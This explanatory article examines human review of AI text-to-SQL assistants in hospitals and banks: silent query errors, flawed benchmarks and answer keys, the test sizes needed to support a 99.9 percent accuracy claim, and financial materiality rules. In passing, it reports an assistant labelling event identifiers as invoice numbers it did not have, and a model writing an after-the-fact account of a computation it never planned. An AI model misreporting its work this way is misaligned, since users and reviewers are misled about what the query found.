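# Human review of AI-written database queries in healthcare and finance

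## How an AI-written query goes wrong and where a person can check it

Human review of AI-written database queries means having a person check the queries an AI system writes, or the results they return, before an organisation relies on them. The AI system, called a text-to-SQL assistant, turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, then runs the query and reports the result. Hospitals, drug companies, banks and insurers keep patient, loan and claims records in such databases. Staff who wanted a figure from them used to ask an analyst who could write SQL. With the assistant, they no longer have to wait for an analyst, but they also lose someone who might have noticed that the question had two meanings or that the data in a table could be misleading.

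An organisation that adopts an AI assistant has to decide which queries a person should still review, even if the supplier reports 99.9 percent accuracy. That decision depends on how queries go wrong, and many wrong queries produce no error message.

### Tables, filters and joins

A relational database stores data in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as a loan, and each column holds one property of it, such as the balance. A key column identifies each row, and other tables can refer to a row by repeating its key. A fictional bank might keep these two tables.

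**loans**

| loan_id | borrower | balance |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Harbour Mills | 10,000,000 |
| L2 | Harbour Mills | 3,000,000 |

**collateral**

| item_id | loan_id | type |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | L1 | warehouse |
| C2 | L1 | machinery |

Loan L1 has two pieces of collateral, assets that the bank can seize if the borrower defaults. Loan L2 has none.

A basic SQL query has three parts. SELECT names the columns wanted, FROM names the table, and WHERE filters the rows, keeping only those that meet a condition. Functions such as SUM, COUNT and MAX condense many rows into one value, and GROUP BY produces a separate value for each group, such as each borrower or ward. JOIN combines rows from two tables wherever they share a key. If one loan matches two collateral rows, the join yields two rows, each with the loan's full balance, and a query that then adds up the balances counts that loan twice.

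### From a question to an answer

Suppose a credit officer asks, "How much secured lending do we have to Harbour Mills?" The assistant first looks for the tables that hold the answer. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that gives a language model tools for listing tables, inspecting them and running queries on MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. At the bank, the model would find the two tables above and infer that a secured loan is one with an entry in the collateral table. It then drafts a query. The database checks that the query is grammatical and that the named tables and columns exist, then runs it and returns rows. The model puts those rows into a sentence for the credit officer.

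Errors can occur at any of these stages. A company database may contain both a "dept" and a "department" table, an example from *SQLens* (2025), and a query on the wrong one will still run. *Text to SQL* (Dave, 2026), a database consultant's blog post, describes the same problem with customer tables, where the official-sounding name often belongs to the abandoned table because it was already taken when someone built the replacement. The written answer can also be wrong. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the case of a query that returns region A while the written answer names region B.

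### A loan counted twice

For the credit officer's question, an assistant could easily draft this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(loans.balance)
FROM loans
JOIN collateral ON loans.loan_id = collateral.loan_id
WHERE loans.borrower = 'Harbour Mills';
```

The join correctly drops the unsecured loan L2. It also turns L1 into two rows:

| loan_id | balance | item_id |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10,000,000 | C1 |
| L1 | 10,000,000 | C2 |

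SUM adds both, and the assistant reports 20 million dollars of secured lending where the bank has 10 million. The database raises no objection, since the query is valid SQL. A correct version uses the collateral table only to test whether a loan appears there:

```sql
SELECT SUM(balance)
FROM loans
WHERE borrower = 'Harbour Mills'
  AND loan_id IN (SELECT loan_id FROM collateral);
```

Real bank data can list the same loan in several records. The European Central Bank (ECB) collects loan-level data on euro-area lending, and its *AnaCredit Manual Part II Datasets and data attributes* (2019) requires one record for each pairing of a loan with an item that secures it. In one example, an investment loan backed by commercial property and a financial guarantee takes up two records. A query that adds up the loan amount across both records counts the loan twice, an error database practitioners call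 a fan trap. *Why Do We Need Semantic Views?* (2026), an engineering post from the database company Snowflake, shows a query counting a single 100-dollar sale as 300 dollars after joining it to its three product lines. The post also includes a query with the same fault, which a language model wrote during the company's own tests.

A correct figure today is weak evidence that the same query will be correct next month, because a faulty query can return the right answer until the data changes. If the bank had registered only the warehouse, the first query above would have returned 10 million, and anyone comparing that figure with the loan file would have accepted it. The query would have started returning a wrong figure on the day someone entered the machinery. Dutta and Moharir measured how often a right answer comes from a faulty computation. They gave a small model 100 benchmark questions,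 and of its 20 correct answers, 11 came from queries that failed the researchers' checks. The sample is tiny, and because the checks compare each query with a single reference, some of the 11 may have been valid queries that used a different method.

### A patient list that is too long

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months, and a value above 9 percent indicates poorly controlled diabetes. A clinic manager asks for "patients whose latest HbA1c is above 9", perhaps in order to call them in. The invented hospital's table reads:

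**hba1c_results**

| patient_id | test_date | hba1c |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2026-02-10 | 10.2 |
| P1 | 2026-08-14 | 7.1 |
| P2 | 2026-03-03 | 8.0 |
| P2 | 2026-09-01 | 9.6 |

Only P2 belongs on the list. An assistant that loses the word "latest" writes:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT patient_id
FROM hba1c_results
WHERE hba1c > 9;
```

This returns everyone who ever had such a value, including P1, whose blood sugar has since come under control. The correct query compares each result's date with the date of that patient's most recent test:

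```sql
SELECT r.patient_id
FROM hba1c_results AS r
WHERE r.hba1c > 9
  AND r.test_date = (SELECT MAX(x.test_date)
                     FROM hba1c_results AS x
                     WHERE x.patient_id = r.patient_id);
```

A less obvious wrong query keeps only the values above 9 and then takes the latest of those. It returns the same wrong list, but a reviewer may think it is correct because it contains MAX.

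Even the corrected query may not fit the purpose, because the manager's request sounds like an official US quality measure that needs different SQL. The 2026 measure, described on the eCQI Resource Center's *Diabetes* page, counts diabetic patients aged 18 to 75 whose most recent result in the year is above 9 percent or missing, as well as those who had no test. A patient without a test has no row in the results table, so neither query would find that patient.

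Such mistakes are common in clinical work. In *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 633 expert-written hospital tasks. They list drift in the definition of the patient group, for instance through loosened diagnosis codes, among the main causes of failure. Al Attrach and colleagues report an error similar to the HbA1c one. When asked for the difference between a patient's last and second-to-last blood pressure readings, their assistant used the first and second-to-last and answered +8 instead of −9.

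### Visible failures, silent errors and questions without one right query

The double-counted loan and the overlong list are silent errors, in which a query runs without an error message but returns a plausible, wrong result. In a visible failure, the database rejects the query, for example because it names a column that does not exist or uses a keyword from another vendor's dialect of SQL. *TAHOE* (2026) distinguishes the two by the source of the warning. The database reports visible failures, but finding a silent error requires either a known correct answer or human review.

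Visible failures waste time but seldom mislead anyone, and software repairs many of them. Many assistants send the error message back to the model and let it try again. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) reports a test in which this loop repaired almost every execution error except timeouts, but none of the silent errors.

As assistants improve, more of their remaining errors are silent, meaning that the query runs but returns the wrong result. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) tested a method that shows the model the database's actual tables and columns before it writes a query. From a sample, the paper estimates that about 469 queries would have failed over wrong tables or columns without the method. With it, only 13 queries failed to execute, while 174 ran and returned the wrong result. In *ESQ-Bench* (2026), 94 of 95 queries ran and 75 of those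 matched the result of the reference query, which is assumed to be correct, leaving 19 silent errors and one visible failure. Both tests used Oracle databases, and the proportions will vary. Of the 471 queries that failed in *DRL* (2026), 254 had faulty filters, joins or similar logic, 47 named a non-existent column and 38 failed to execute for other reasons.

Some faulty queries run without an error message and return a result that looks like good news. *EHR-Complex* (2026) points out that MIMIC-IV stores diagnosis codes without the dot, so diabetes appears as 25000 instead of the 250.00 used in medical texts. A query that filters for 250.00 will run but return no patients, as if nobody had diabetes.

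A query can also go wrong because the user's question is ambiguous or unanswerable. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as ambiguous if two or more queries answer it correctly but could return different results. "List recent courses" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify how recent. A question is unanswerable if the database lacks the information needed to answer it. For example, a university database may list teachers and courses but not link them, so it cannot show who teaches what. The assistant should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. If a question is unanswerable, the assistant should abstain, which means declining to answer, and explain what is missing.

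If an assistant doesn't flag an ambiguous or unanswerable question, it can return a wrong answer without warning. Al Attrach and colleagues asked for the number of current patients aged 60 or above. One model counted everyone without a recorded death and returned 44, while the reference query counted those not yet discharged and returned 1. Another model was asked for invoice numbers, which the database does not hold, and returned event identifiers labelled as invoice numbers. It gave answers of that kind to 12 of 100 unanswerable questions.

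A correct query can also do harm by showing users data they have no right to see. A ward clerk who asks for a colleague's HIV result, or a bank employee who looks up a neighbour's overdraft, may get an accurate answer. Checking the SQL against the question won't catch this, because the problem is that the person asking isn't allowed to see the data. The main defence is for the database to enforce each user's access rights, but this fails if the assistant logs in under its own account with broad access.

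### Reading data and changing it

All the queries so far only read data. SQL can also change a database: INSERT adds rows, UPDATE overwrites values and DELETE removes rows. A wrong read leaves the records intact, and someone can run a better query afterwards. But an UPDATE meant to set one balance to zero will set every balance in the table to zero if it lacks its WHERE filter.

Organisations can rule out this danger almost automatically. M3, for example, passes each query through a validator that blocks anything other than a SELECT statement, although its developers list formal security testing as future work. A read-only database account adds a second barrier. Neither prevents silent errors such as the inflated loan total and the overlong patient list, which both came from SELECT statements. The results of a read can also lead to changes later, as when a hospital loads the patient list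 into the system that sends recall letters.

### Four points at which a person can act

**Approval in advance** means that experts define terms such as "secured lending" or "latest HbA1c" before anyone asks a question. They tie each term to an exact database expression in a semantic layer, which is a maintained set of such definitions. They may also approve complete queries, known as verified queries, for the assistant to reuse. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) explains that the model then applies stated meanings instead of inferring them from table names. One approval can prevent the same double count for every later user. Snowflake claims that queries on its version of such a layer will avoid the traps entirely, but it sells the product, and the claim depends on the experts having defined the tables and their links correctly. Approval in advance does little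 for a question that nobody foresaw, and the assistant can still pick the wrong approved definition, such as the official diabetes measure when the manager wanted only patients with a high result.

**Before a query runs**, a reviewer can compare the SQL, or a faithful description of it, with the question and still stop a harmful change or an improper disclosure. A reviewer who knows SQL can spot the missing date condition in the HbA1c query from the text alone. The loan query is harder to check because its text doesn't show that one loan may have several collateral items, so the reviewer has to know the data. Dutta and Moharir propose that the assistant first write a short record of the tables, join keys, filters and calculation it intends to use. They want this done before the model sees any values, because a model that already has a result can produce a plausible account of a computation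 it never planned. Their experiment did not test that last idea.

**Checking a result before use** relies on what the reviewer knows about the world. A credit officer who remembers that Harbour Mills owes 13 million in total will reject a result showing 20 million of secured lending. A nurse who opens P1's chart sees the 7.1. These checks need no SQL and also catch a written answer that contradicts the rows beneath it. They are poor at finding omissions, because a patient the query missed is not on the list for anyone to look up. Al Attrach and colleagues warn that non-experts struggle to notice when their question has been misread because the results "appear well-formed". The check also comes too late to prevent an improper disclosure to whoever opened the result.

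**Sampling afterwards** means that reviewers take some past queries from a log and work through them again. This lets them estimate how often the assistant errs and find recurring mistakes, which experts can then fix in the semantic layer. It comes too late to stop a wrong figure going into a report or a wrong letter reaching a patient, and a small sample will usually miss a rare fault. The log has to hold the question, the SQL, the answer and some way to recover the data as it stood at the time. Without the original data, a rerun of the Harbour Mills query may give a different total because the borrower has since repaid part of the loan.

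## What a 99.9 percent accuracy figure means and how it could be proved

An accuracy of 99.9 percent means one wrong answer per thousand questions. A bank whose staff ask 2,000 questions a day would get about two wrong answers a day, without knowing which two. Whether the bank can believe the figure depends on which questions the supplier counted and how it decided that an answer was right. Suppliers use "accuracy" for at least four measurements, and the same assistant can score 99.9 percent on one and far less on another.

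### Four measurements called accuracy

Most published figures give execution accuracy on a public benchmark, the share of test questions on which the assistant's query returns the same result as the reference query. Buyers can compare products because they all answer the same questions, but the test conditions are easier than those in an office. BIRD, a widely used benchmark with 95 databases on subjects from hockey to healthcare, supplies hints with its questions. One hint is that a loan requires the account type "owner", which a loan officer would be unlikely to add to a question. In May 2024 a system from IBM Research scored 67.86 percent with the hints and 57.13 percent without them, according to the leaderboard on BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*.

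An organisation can instead test the assistant on its own questions and database. This is closer to the real work, but the result depends on who picks the questions. If the team that built the semantic layer also writes the test, the questions will tend to use the terms the layer defines.

A supplier may also count only the questions that the assistant chose to answer. Suppose staff ask 10,000 questions, and the assistant abstains on 4,000 and gets 6 of the other 6,000 wrong. Its accuracy is then 99.9 percent at a coverage of 60 percent. If it had attempted the other 4,000 and got one in ten wrong, its accuracy would have been 95.9 percent. Abstaining is good behaviour, although an analyst still has to answer those 4,000 questions. The supplier can honestly report 99.9 percent as long as it reports the coverage alongside it.

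The user cares whether the answer is correct for their purpose, and the clinic manager's HbA1c list may not be, even when the query matches the request. Benchmarks seldom measure this, because they treat each question as complete. *BIRD-INTERACT* comes closer, with 600 tasks that contain ambiguous questions and follow-up questions, so the model has to find out what the user wants. GPT-5, a model from 2025, completed 8.67 percent of the tasks in one setting and 17 percent in another. Newer models may well do better, but GPT-5 itself would score far higher on a test whose questions needed no clarification.

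### How a benchmark marks an answer

*How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) explains that BIRD marks answers mechanically, counting an answer as correct if it returns the same set of rows as the reference query. A set has no order and no repeats, so an assistant passes even if it lists the five largest borrowers in the wrong order, or lists the same patient three times where the reference lists her once.

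A wrong query can also pass because it happens to return the right result on the data used, as could have happened with the Harbour Mills loan. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, measured how often this happens. They rewarded a model during training whenever its query's result matched the reference result, and checked the rewarded queries with VeriEQL, a program that looks for small databases on which two queries would give different results. On average, VeriEQL rejected 32.8 percent of the rewarded queries. In one case, the reference query averaged a customer's order totals, while the model's query averaged the prices of single order lines. The results matched only because each of that customer's orders had a single line.

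The one-third figure can't be applied to all benchmark passes. It comes from a model in training on its practice questions, and some of the differences VeriEQL finds may appear only with data that a real company would never hold. But the rate did not fall as the model improved, so there is no reason to expect the problem to go away as models get better.

Marking can also fail correct answers. Microsoft's *SQL query generation from natural language* (2026) describes a question about the percentage of returned goods with a warranty claim. The assistant's answer matched the reference result of 53.30, but it also included the number of returns and the number of claims, and the marking program at first failed it for the extra columns. Loosening such rules raised the measured accuracy considerably without any change to the assistant. Wrong reference queries are a more serious cause of undeserved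 failures, and they are common.

### Current scores and vendors' claims

In June 2026 Google announced that Gemini-SQL2, a system built on its Gemini 3.1 Pro model, had scored 80.04 percent on BIRD. According to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9 percent. Google had not released a paper or the system. Gemini-SQL2's score belongs to BIRD's single-model track, which, as Google Cloud explains, restricts the elaborate preparation and retrieval steps that products often add around a model. Those steps help, but in spring 2026 Zhu and Choi still put the best multi-stage systems more than 10 points below the 92.96 percent that data engineers and database students scored on BIRD.

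Zhu and Choi's model reached the human level, though on a corrected version of BIRD with 498 questions, where it scored 93.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 91.3 to 95.6). They then repeated the test with 16 attempts per question, took the most common result, and read through the failures. By their count, 20 of the roughly 29 remaining failures came from ambiguous questions that the model had interpreted defensibly. If those 20 are counted as correct, about 9 errors remain, or 1.8 percent of the questions, which is 18 times the error rate in a 99.9 percent claim. The test also favoured the model, because they had trained it on corrected questions from the same benchmark.

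Spider 2.0 is harder, with databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard covers 547 questions for databases hosted by Snowflake. At the end of May 2026, a system called Native mini led with 90.31 percent, followed by an entry from AT&T and RelationalAI with 86.28 percent. These scores need some caution because XLANG Lab published the expected answers in December 2024 so that developers could test their systems, and developers can also use the answers to tune them. One of Zhu and Choi's models, trained only on BIRD questions, scored 55.58 percent on the same set even with 128 attempts per question. Part of that gap surely reflects better engineering for large databases, but nobody outside the teams can tell how much reflects familiarity with the test.

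Scores tend to fall again on a company's own data. *BenchPress* (Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharp drop on BEAVER, a benchmark drawn from the query logs of private organisations. Its main data warehouse, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has 99 tables, and an average query uses 4.2 of them, more than twice as many as in BIRD. MIT staff also use terms that outsiders would not know, such as "J-term" for a one-month term in January, and hospitals and banks have their own internal terms too.

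Microsoft's engineers tested assistants they had built on databases with obscure column names and little documentation, and reached about 75 percent accuracy. Accuracy depended heavily on the set-up. Genie, a commercial product on Microsoft's cloud, scored 9.5 percent without descriptions, 69.23 percent once the engineers added column descriptions and business instructions, and 88.5 percent after three rounds of storing corrected queries for reuse. Microsoft notes that such feedback works best for known or repeated questions, so the last figure may not carry over to new ones. Most of the remaining failures were silent errors. One query added up only five of eight cost fields, so its total was 46 percent too low.

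The report does not give the number of test questions, but its percentages fit a very small test. Its best result for a custom assistant, 80.77 percent, matches 21 right answers out of 26. With so few questions, the true accuracy could be anywhere between about 60 and 90 percent.

Some sales claims are bold compared with these measurements. *Achieve near-100% accurate text-to-SQL for your agentic apps* (Papakonstantinou and Sherkat, 2025) advertises "accuracy approaching 100%" for a feature of AlloyDB, Google's database product, and mentions levels above 95 or even 99 percent. It gives no test set or measured result. It describes a procedure in which the customer's developers supply templates, which pair a type of question with an approved query, and "facets", which pair a single phrase such as "near good schools" with a condition in SQL. The assistant also shows users how it interpreted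 the question, so that they can notice a misreading.

This is approval in advance, and it could well bring a narrow application close to 100 percent on the questions its developers foresaw. In that case, the 99.9 percent claim describes what a customer might achieve after enough work. The 80.04 percent that Google reports for BIRD measures something different, because it comes from a test on questions the model had to work out for itself.

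### Wrong answers in the answer key

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked the reference queries for 498 BIRD questions and for the 121 Spider 2.0 questions that had published reference queries. An AI reviewer first examined each question, running up to 30 queries against the database, and reported any suspected faults. Two of the researchers then judged each reported fault independently, and the whole team discussed disagreements. The team also looked for the same kinds of fault in other questions on the same databases and added errors that an earlier audit had found.

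They found faults in 263 of the BIRD questions, or 52.8 percent, and in 76 of the Spider 2.0 questions, or 62.8 percent. More than half of the faulty questions in each benchmark came from misunderstanding the database. In four Spider 2.0 questions, the reference query joined tables without removing duplicates, the same mistake that doubled the Harbour Mills loan. Other reference queries relied on wrong facts. In a BIRD medical database, nine questions calculated a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which overstates the age by a year until the patient's birthday. The annotators of a schools database believed that "K-12" meant grades 1 to 12 and so wrongly counted kindergarten children.

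The error rates are high partly because the definition is broad. A question counts as faulty if it is ambiguous or comes with a misleading hint, even when its reference query reflects a reasonable interpretation. In the fully corrected version of the BIRD questions, the correctors changed 26.5 percent of the reference queries. That is a better estimate of how often the reference queries needed correction, but it is still hundreds of times too high to test a claim of 99.9 percent accuracy.

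To measure how the faults affect scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 BIRD questions at random, corrected the 48 that needed it and ran 16 open-source assistants on both versions. Twelve assistants scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to a tie for first. For 12 of the questions newly marked correct for CHESS, the researchers had changed only the reference query. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second place to eleventh and GSR from fourth to thirteenth, while MAC-SQL rose from fourteenth to fifth.

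The researchers also compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking on the 100 uncorrected questions agreed well with the ranking on the full BIRD development set (0.85), but only weakly with the ranking on the same 100 questions after correction (0.32). With only 100 questions, a few answers can move an assistant several places, so the new ranking is as provisional as the old one. Still, a buyer who had relied on the leaderboard would have had little assurance of getting the better product.

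Wrong reference queries also make the 90.31 percent score on Spider 2.0 hard to interpret. Jin and Zhu audited a version from before October 2025, when XLANG Lab updated the reference queries and may have removed many of the faults. In the audited version, an assistant could pass seven of the questions only by deleting quotation marks from its results, a step not stated in the questions. An assistant that passes such a question has probably learned quirks of the benchmark that are of no use to a hospital.

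If five reference results in a 1,000-question test are wrong, a perfect assistant disagrees with all five and scores 99.5 percent. An assistant that scores 99.9 percent on the same test disagrees with only one reference result, so it must have repeated at least four of the five mistakes. When the answer key's error rate exceeds the error rate being tested, a higher score is evidence of a worse assistant.

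If experts examine every disagreement between an assistant and the reference but no matching answers, they can restore marks to an assistant that was right when the reference was wrong, but they will miss mistakes that the two share, because those count as passes. In two of the 100 questions, an assistant called SFT CodeS-15B had gained marks by making the same mistake as the annotator, counting duplicates as separate items. A sound test therefore also needs experts to check the matching answers, or at least a good sample of them.

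Preparing a clean answer key is slow work. Zhu and Choi corrected about 2,500 of BIRD's training questions and found at least one error in 61.1 percent of them. The AI reviewer that helped them was right about 90.6 percent of the errors it reported, but it found only 24.5 percent of all errors. When a second expert checked the first corrections made by the experts, 16.2 percent failed, and some questions took four rounds. Even then, Zhu and Choi do not claim to have found every error.

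### How many questions a proof takes

Suppose an organisation has a flawless answer key and draws its test questions at random from real use. If the assistant's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it answers *n* independent questions in a row correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assistant with an error rate of 0.1 percent would therefore answer 1,000 questions without a mistake 37 percent of the time, so a perfect score on 1,000 questions is weak evidence that the error rate is below 0.1 percent.

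The usual standard is 95 percent confidence. It requires a test so long that an assistant with an error rate of 0.1 percent or more would pass it at most 5 percent of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To support a claim of 99.9 percent accuracy, the organisation needs to test about 3,000 questions with no failures. This figure comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides 3 by the error rate, here 0.1 percent.

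If the test allows one failure, the formula has to include the chance of exactly one wrong answer, which can fall on any of the *n* questions:

0.999ⁿ + *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This gives about 4,740 questions. Each further failure adds to the length.

| Wrong answers allowed | Questions needed to show an error rate below 0.1 percent |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
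| 5 | about 10,500 |

The public benchmarks are too short to prove 99.9 percent accuracy, even if their answer keys were perfect. BIRD's hidden test set has 1,789 questions, as *LuthorSQL* (2026) notes, and a flawless score on it would show only that the error rate is below 0.17 percent. For the 547 questions of Spider 2.0, the limit is 0.55 percent. A supplier who got 999 of 1,000 questions right can truthfully report 99.9 percent on that test, but the result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.47 percent, nearly five times the 0.1 percent measured.

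The organisation has to fix the number of allowed failures before it starts. Suppose it passes the assistant if 3,000 questions produce no failures, but after one failure it extends the test to 4,740 questions and passes the assistant if there are no more. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 0.1 percent would then pass almost 8 percent of the time instead of 5. Correcting the assistant after a failure and running the same questions again is worse, because the correction was based on those questions.

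Good products can also fail this test. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.05 percent, half the maximum the supplier promises, has only a 22 percent chance of answering 3,000 questions without a mistake. At 0.01 percent, the chance is 74 percent. A supplier whose product only just meets the standard will therefore usually fail to prove it, and will need one of the longer tests, which allow a few mistakes.

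Reference queries also take a lot of work. If an expert needs 20 minutes to write and check each one, 3,000 take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work, not counting any second opinion. BenchPress, built by Wenz and colleagues, shortens this by starting from logged queries that analysts have already written. A language model proposes four descriptions of each query in ordinary language, and an expert picks or edits the one that fits. But a logged query can be wrong too, and a description written from the SQL will tend to be more precise than what a hurried nurse would type.

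### What breaks the calculation

The calculation holds only if the test questions resemble the questions that staff will ask. A log of analysts' queries contains what people asked when they needed an analyst. Once a ward manager can ask the assistant directly, she will ask different questions and word them differently, and some will have no answer in the database. A test that leaves out unanswerable questions cannot detect errors like the invented invoice numbers in the earlier example. Random samples from the assistant's own log are better, but they also become outdated, because people give the assistant harder work as they come to trust it.

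A test result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. When Microsoft's engineers revised only the instructions to one of their assistants, its accuracy on their small test rose from 65.38 to 76.92 percent. A revision can also lower accuracy. Suppliers replace the underlying model every few months, and the organisation adds tables, renames columns and edits definitions. After any such change, the 3,000 correct answers are evidence only about the earlier version. Running the old questions again will reveal some new faults, but it won't prove the new version's accuracy if developers have been using those questions to improve the assistant.

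The assumption that errors are independent is probably the one that fails most often. Errors cluster because one wrong idea affects every question that depends on it. In Jin and Zhu's audit, human annotators got nine questions wrong because of one mistaken rule for calculating age. Models' errors cluster too. When Zhu and Choi trained a model on uncorrected BIRD data, it removed duplicates properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it. In an organisation, the mistake may be in the semantic layer. If the definition of "secured lending" doesn't exclude repaid loans, every question about secured lending will return a wrong figure, however it is worded.

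Clusters make a test smaller than it looks. Imagine 3,000 questions that consist of 100 business terms with 30 questions for each, and suppose that a wrong definition spoils all 30. The test then contains only 100 independent trials, and a perfect score shows merely that fewer than about 3 percent of the definitions are wrong. In less extreme cases, survey statisticians divide the number of questions by

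1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of questions in each cluster and *r* measures how strongly errors within a cluster go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With 30 questions per cluster and a modest *r* of 0.1, the 3,000 questions are worth about 770. A perfect score would then support an error rate below roughly 0.4 percent.

In use, clustered errors are spread unevenly over time. An assistant with one wrong definition in a thousand may give correct answers for weeks, then return forty wrong figures on the day the credit department prepares its quarterly review.

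### What an average can hide

Even a well-founded accuracy figure of 99.9 percent is an average over easy and hard questions. Suppose a hospital's staff ask 10,000 questions in a month. Most are routine, such as how many patients are on a ward, but 500 combine several tables, dates and exclusions.

| Questions | Number | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,500 | 5 | 0.05 percent |
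| Hard | 500 | 5 | 1 percent |
| All | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 percent |

The overall accuracy is 99.9 percent, but the assistant gets one in a hundred hard questions wrong, and those account for half of all errors. If it made no mistakes on routine questions, as many as 1,000 of the 10,000 questions could have a 1 percent error rate without lowering overall accuracy below 99.9 percent.

Differences of this kind, and far larger ones, appear wherever researchers report results by difficulty. *LuthorSQL* describes a system that averaged 68.03 percent accuracy on BIRD's hidden test set, with 77.24 percent on simple questions, 64.86 percent on moderate ones and 43.51 percent on challenging ones. The average would be of little use to an organisation whose staff mostly ask challenging questions.

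A random test is a poor way to find a group of questions that the assistant answers less accurately. Of 3,000 questions drawn from the hospital's log, about 150 would be hard ones. If the assistant's error rate on hard questions were 1 percent, it would still have a 22 percent chance of answering all 150 correctly. That result would show only that the error rate on hard questions is below 2 percent. The hospital would need 300 hard questions without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 percent, and 3,000 to show that the assistant meets the 99.9 percent standard on hard questions.

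## How error tolerance is set in finance

A bank that knows its assistant's error rate still has to decide which errors to accept. People in finance faced this question long before AI, with figures from clerks, spreadsheets and reporting software. Accountants and bank supervisors set the tolerance according to how a figure will be used, whatever tool produced it. The tool affects only how much checking the bank needs to stay within that tolerance.

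### One assistant, four uses

The faulty query in the Harbour Mills example reported 20 million dollars of secured lending when the bank had 10 million. Suppose an analyst at a bank with 4 billion dollars of loans runs that query while exploring which industries the bank lends to. The error inflates the bank's total by a quarter of a percent, and someone will check again before the bank commits any money. For this use, the bank can tolerate a fair number of wrong answers, as long as nobody acts on them directly.

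If a figure from a query goes into a bank's audited accounts, investors will rely on it without being able to check it. The bank then has to ask whether an error in it could change their view of the bank.

In a report to a regulator, a much smaller error can matter because the figure may be close to a legal limit. International rules require a bank's total capital to be at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, before extra buffers. A bank with 1,003 million dollars of capital and 12,500 million of risk-weighted assets reports a ratio of 8.02 percent. If a query has left out 50 million of those assets, the true ratio is 7.99 percent, so a 0.4 percent error in the assets has hidden a breach.

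A list of accounts flagged for possible money laundering needs a different kind of error tolerance. US banks must report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars, so investigators look for customers who repeatedly deposit slightly less. An account listed by mistake takes some of an investigator's time. A suspicious account left off the list is not investigated, and the bank may fail to file a legally required report. A single accuracy percentage does not distinguish between these errors. If 400 of a million accounts are suspicious, a query that returns an empty list is still 99.96 percent accurate.

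| Use of the result | Error that matters most | What sets the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Internal exploration | One that someone acts on without a second look | The bank's own judgement |
| Audited accounts | One that could change a reader's judgement | Materiality |
| Regulatory return | One that hides a breach of a limit | The regulator's rules |
| Money-laundering list | A missing account | The duty to report suspicious activity |

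### Materiality in company accounts

In financial reporting, an error is material if it could change a reasonable reader's judgement. By 1999, some companies and auditors were treating any misstatement below 5 percent as harmless. That year, in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99), the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted 5 percent as a rule of thumb for a first assessment, but said that companies must then consider all the circumstances.

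For a bank with a pre-tax profit of 80 million dollars, the rule of thumb gives a threshold of 4 million dollars. A smaller error can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts or masks a change in the earnings trend. It can also be material if it affects compliance with a regulation or loan agreement, increases managers' pay or conceals an unlawful transaction. In the capital example above, an error of less than half a percent would probably be material because it hides a breach.

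One factor in SAB 99 is whether an error is in an item that the company can measure precisely or in an estimate, which always carries some uncertainty. A database query that totals the bank's loan balances on 31 December has one right answer, so the bank cannot excuse an error in that total as the normal imprecision of an estimate. More imprecision is acceptable in its allowance for future loan losses, but the data behind that estimate should still be correct.

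Companies must also consider small misstatements together. Errors from one wrong definition in the semantic layer can all be in the same direction and add up, whereas random errors would partly cancel out. A company may not leave in an error it knows about just because the error is immaterial. SAB 99 warns that deliberate misstatements can be unlawful even when they are small, for instance when managers use them to smooth earnings.

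Auditors use materiality to set a working amount for the accounts as a whole and a lower one, called tolerable misstatement, for individual balances, so that several undetected errors are unlikely to add up to a material one. For the bank above, these might be $4 million and $3 million.

### What 59 correct items show

Auditors also test whether a company follows its own procedures. If a bank requires a second officer to approve every large loan, the auditor can check a sample of large loans for that approval. A loan without it is a deviation, and the tolerable deviation rate is the highest rate at which the auditor would still rely on the procedure. Auditors use their judgement to set that rate under *AS 2315: Audit Sampling*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing rules for companies listed in the US. A common choice is 5 percent, tested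 at 95 percent confidence.

That choice leads to a sample of 59 items with no deviations, by the same calculation that gave about 3,000 questions for a limit of 0.1 percent. If 5 percent of all loans lacked approval, the chance of drawing 59 in a row that were in order would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

or just under 5 percent. With 58 items it would be 5.1 percent, slightly too high. So if the auditor finds no deviations among 59 items, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 5 percent. If her plan allows for one deviation, she needs 93 items.

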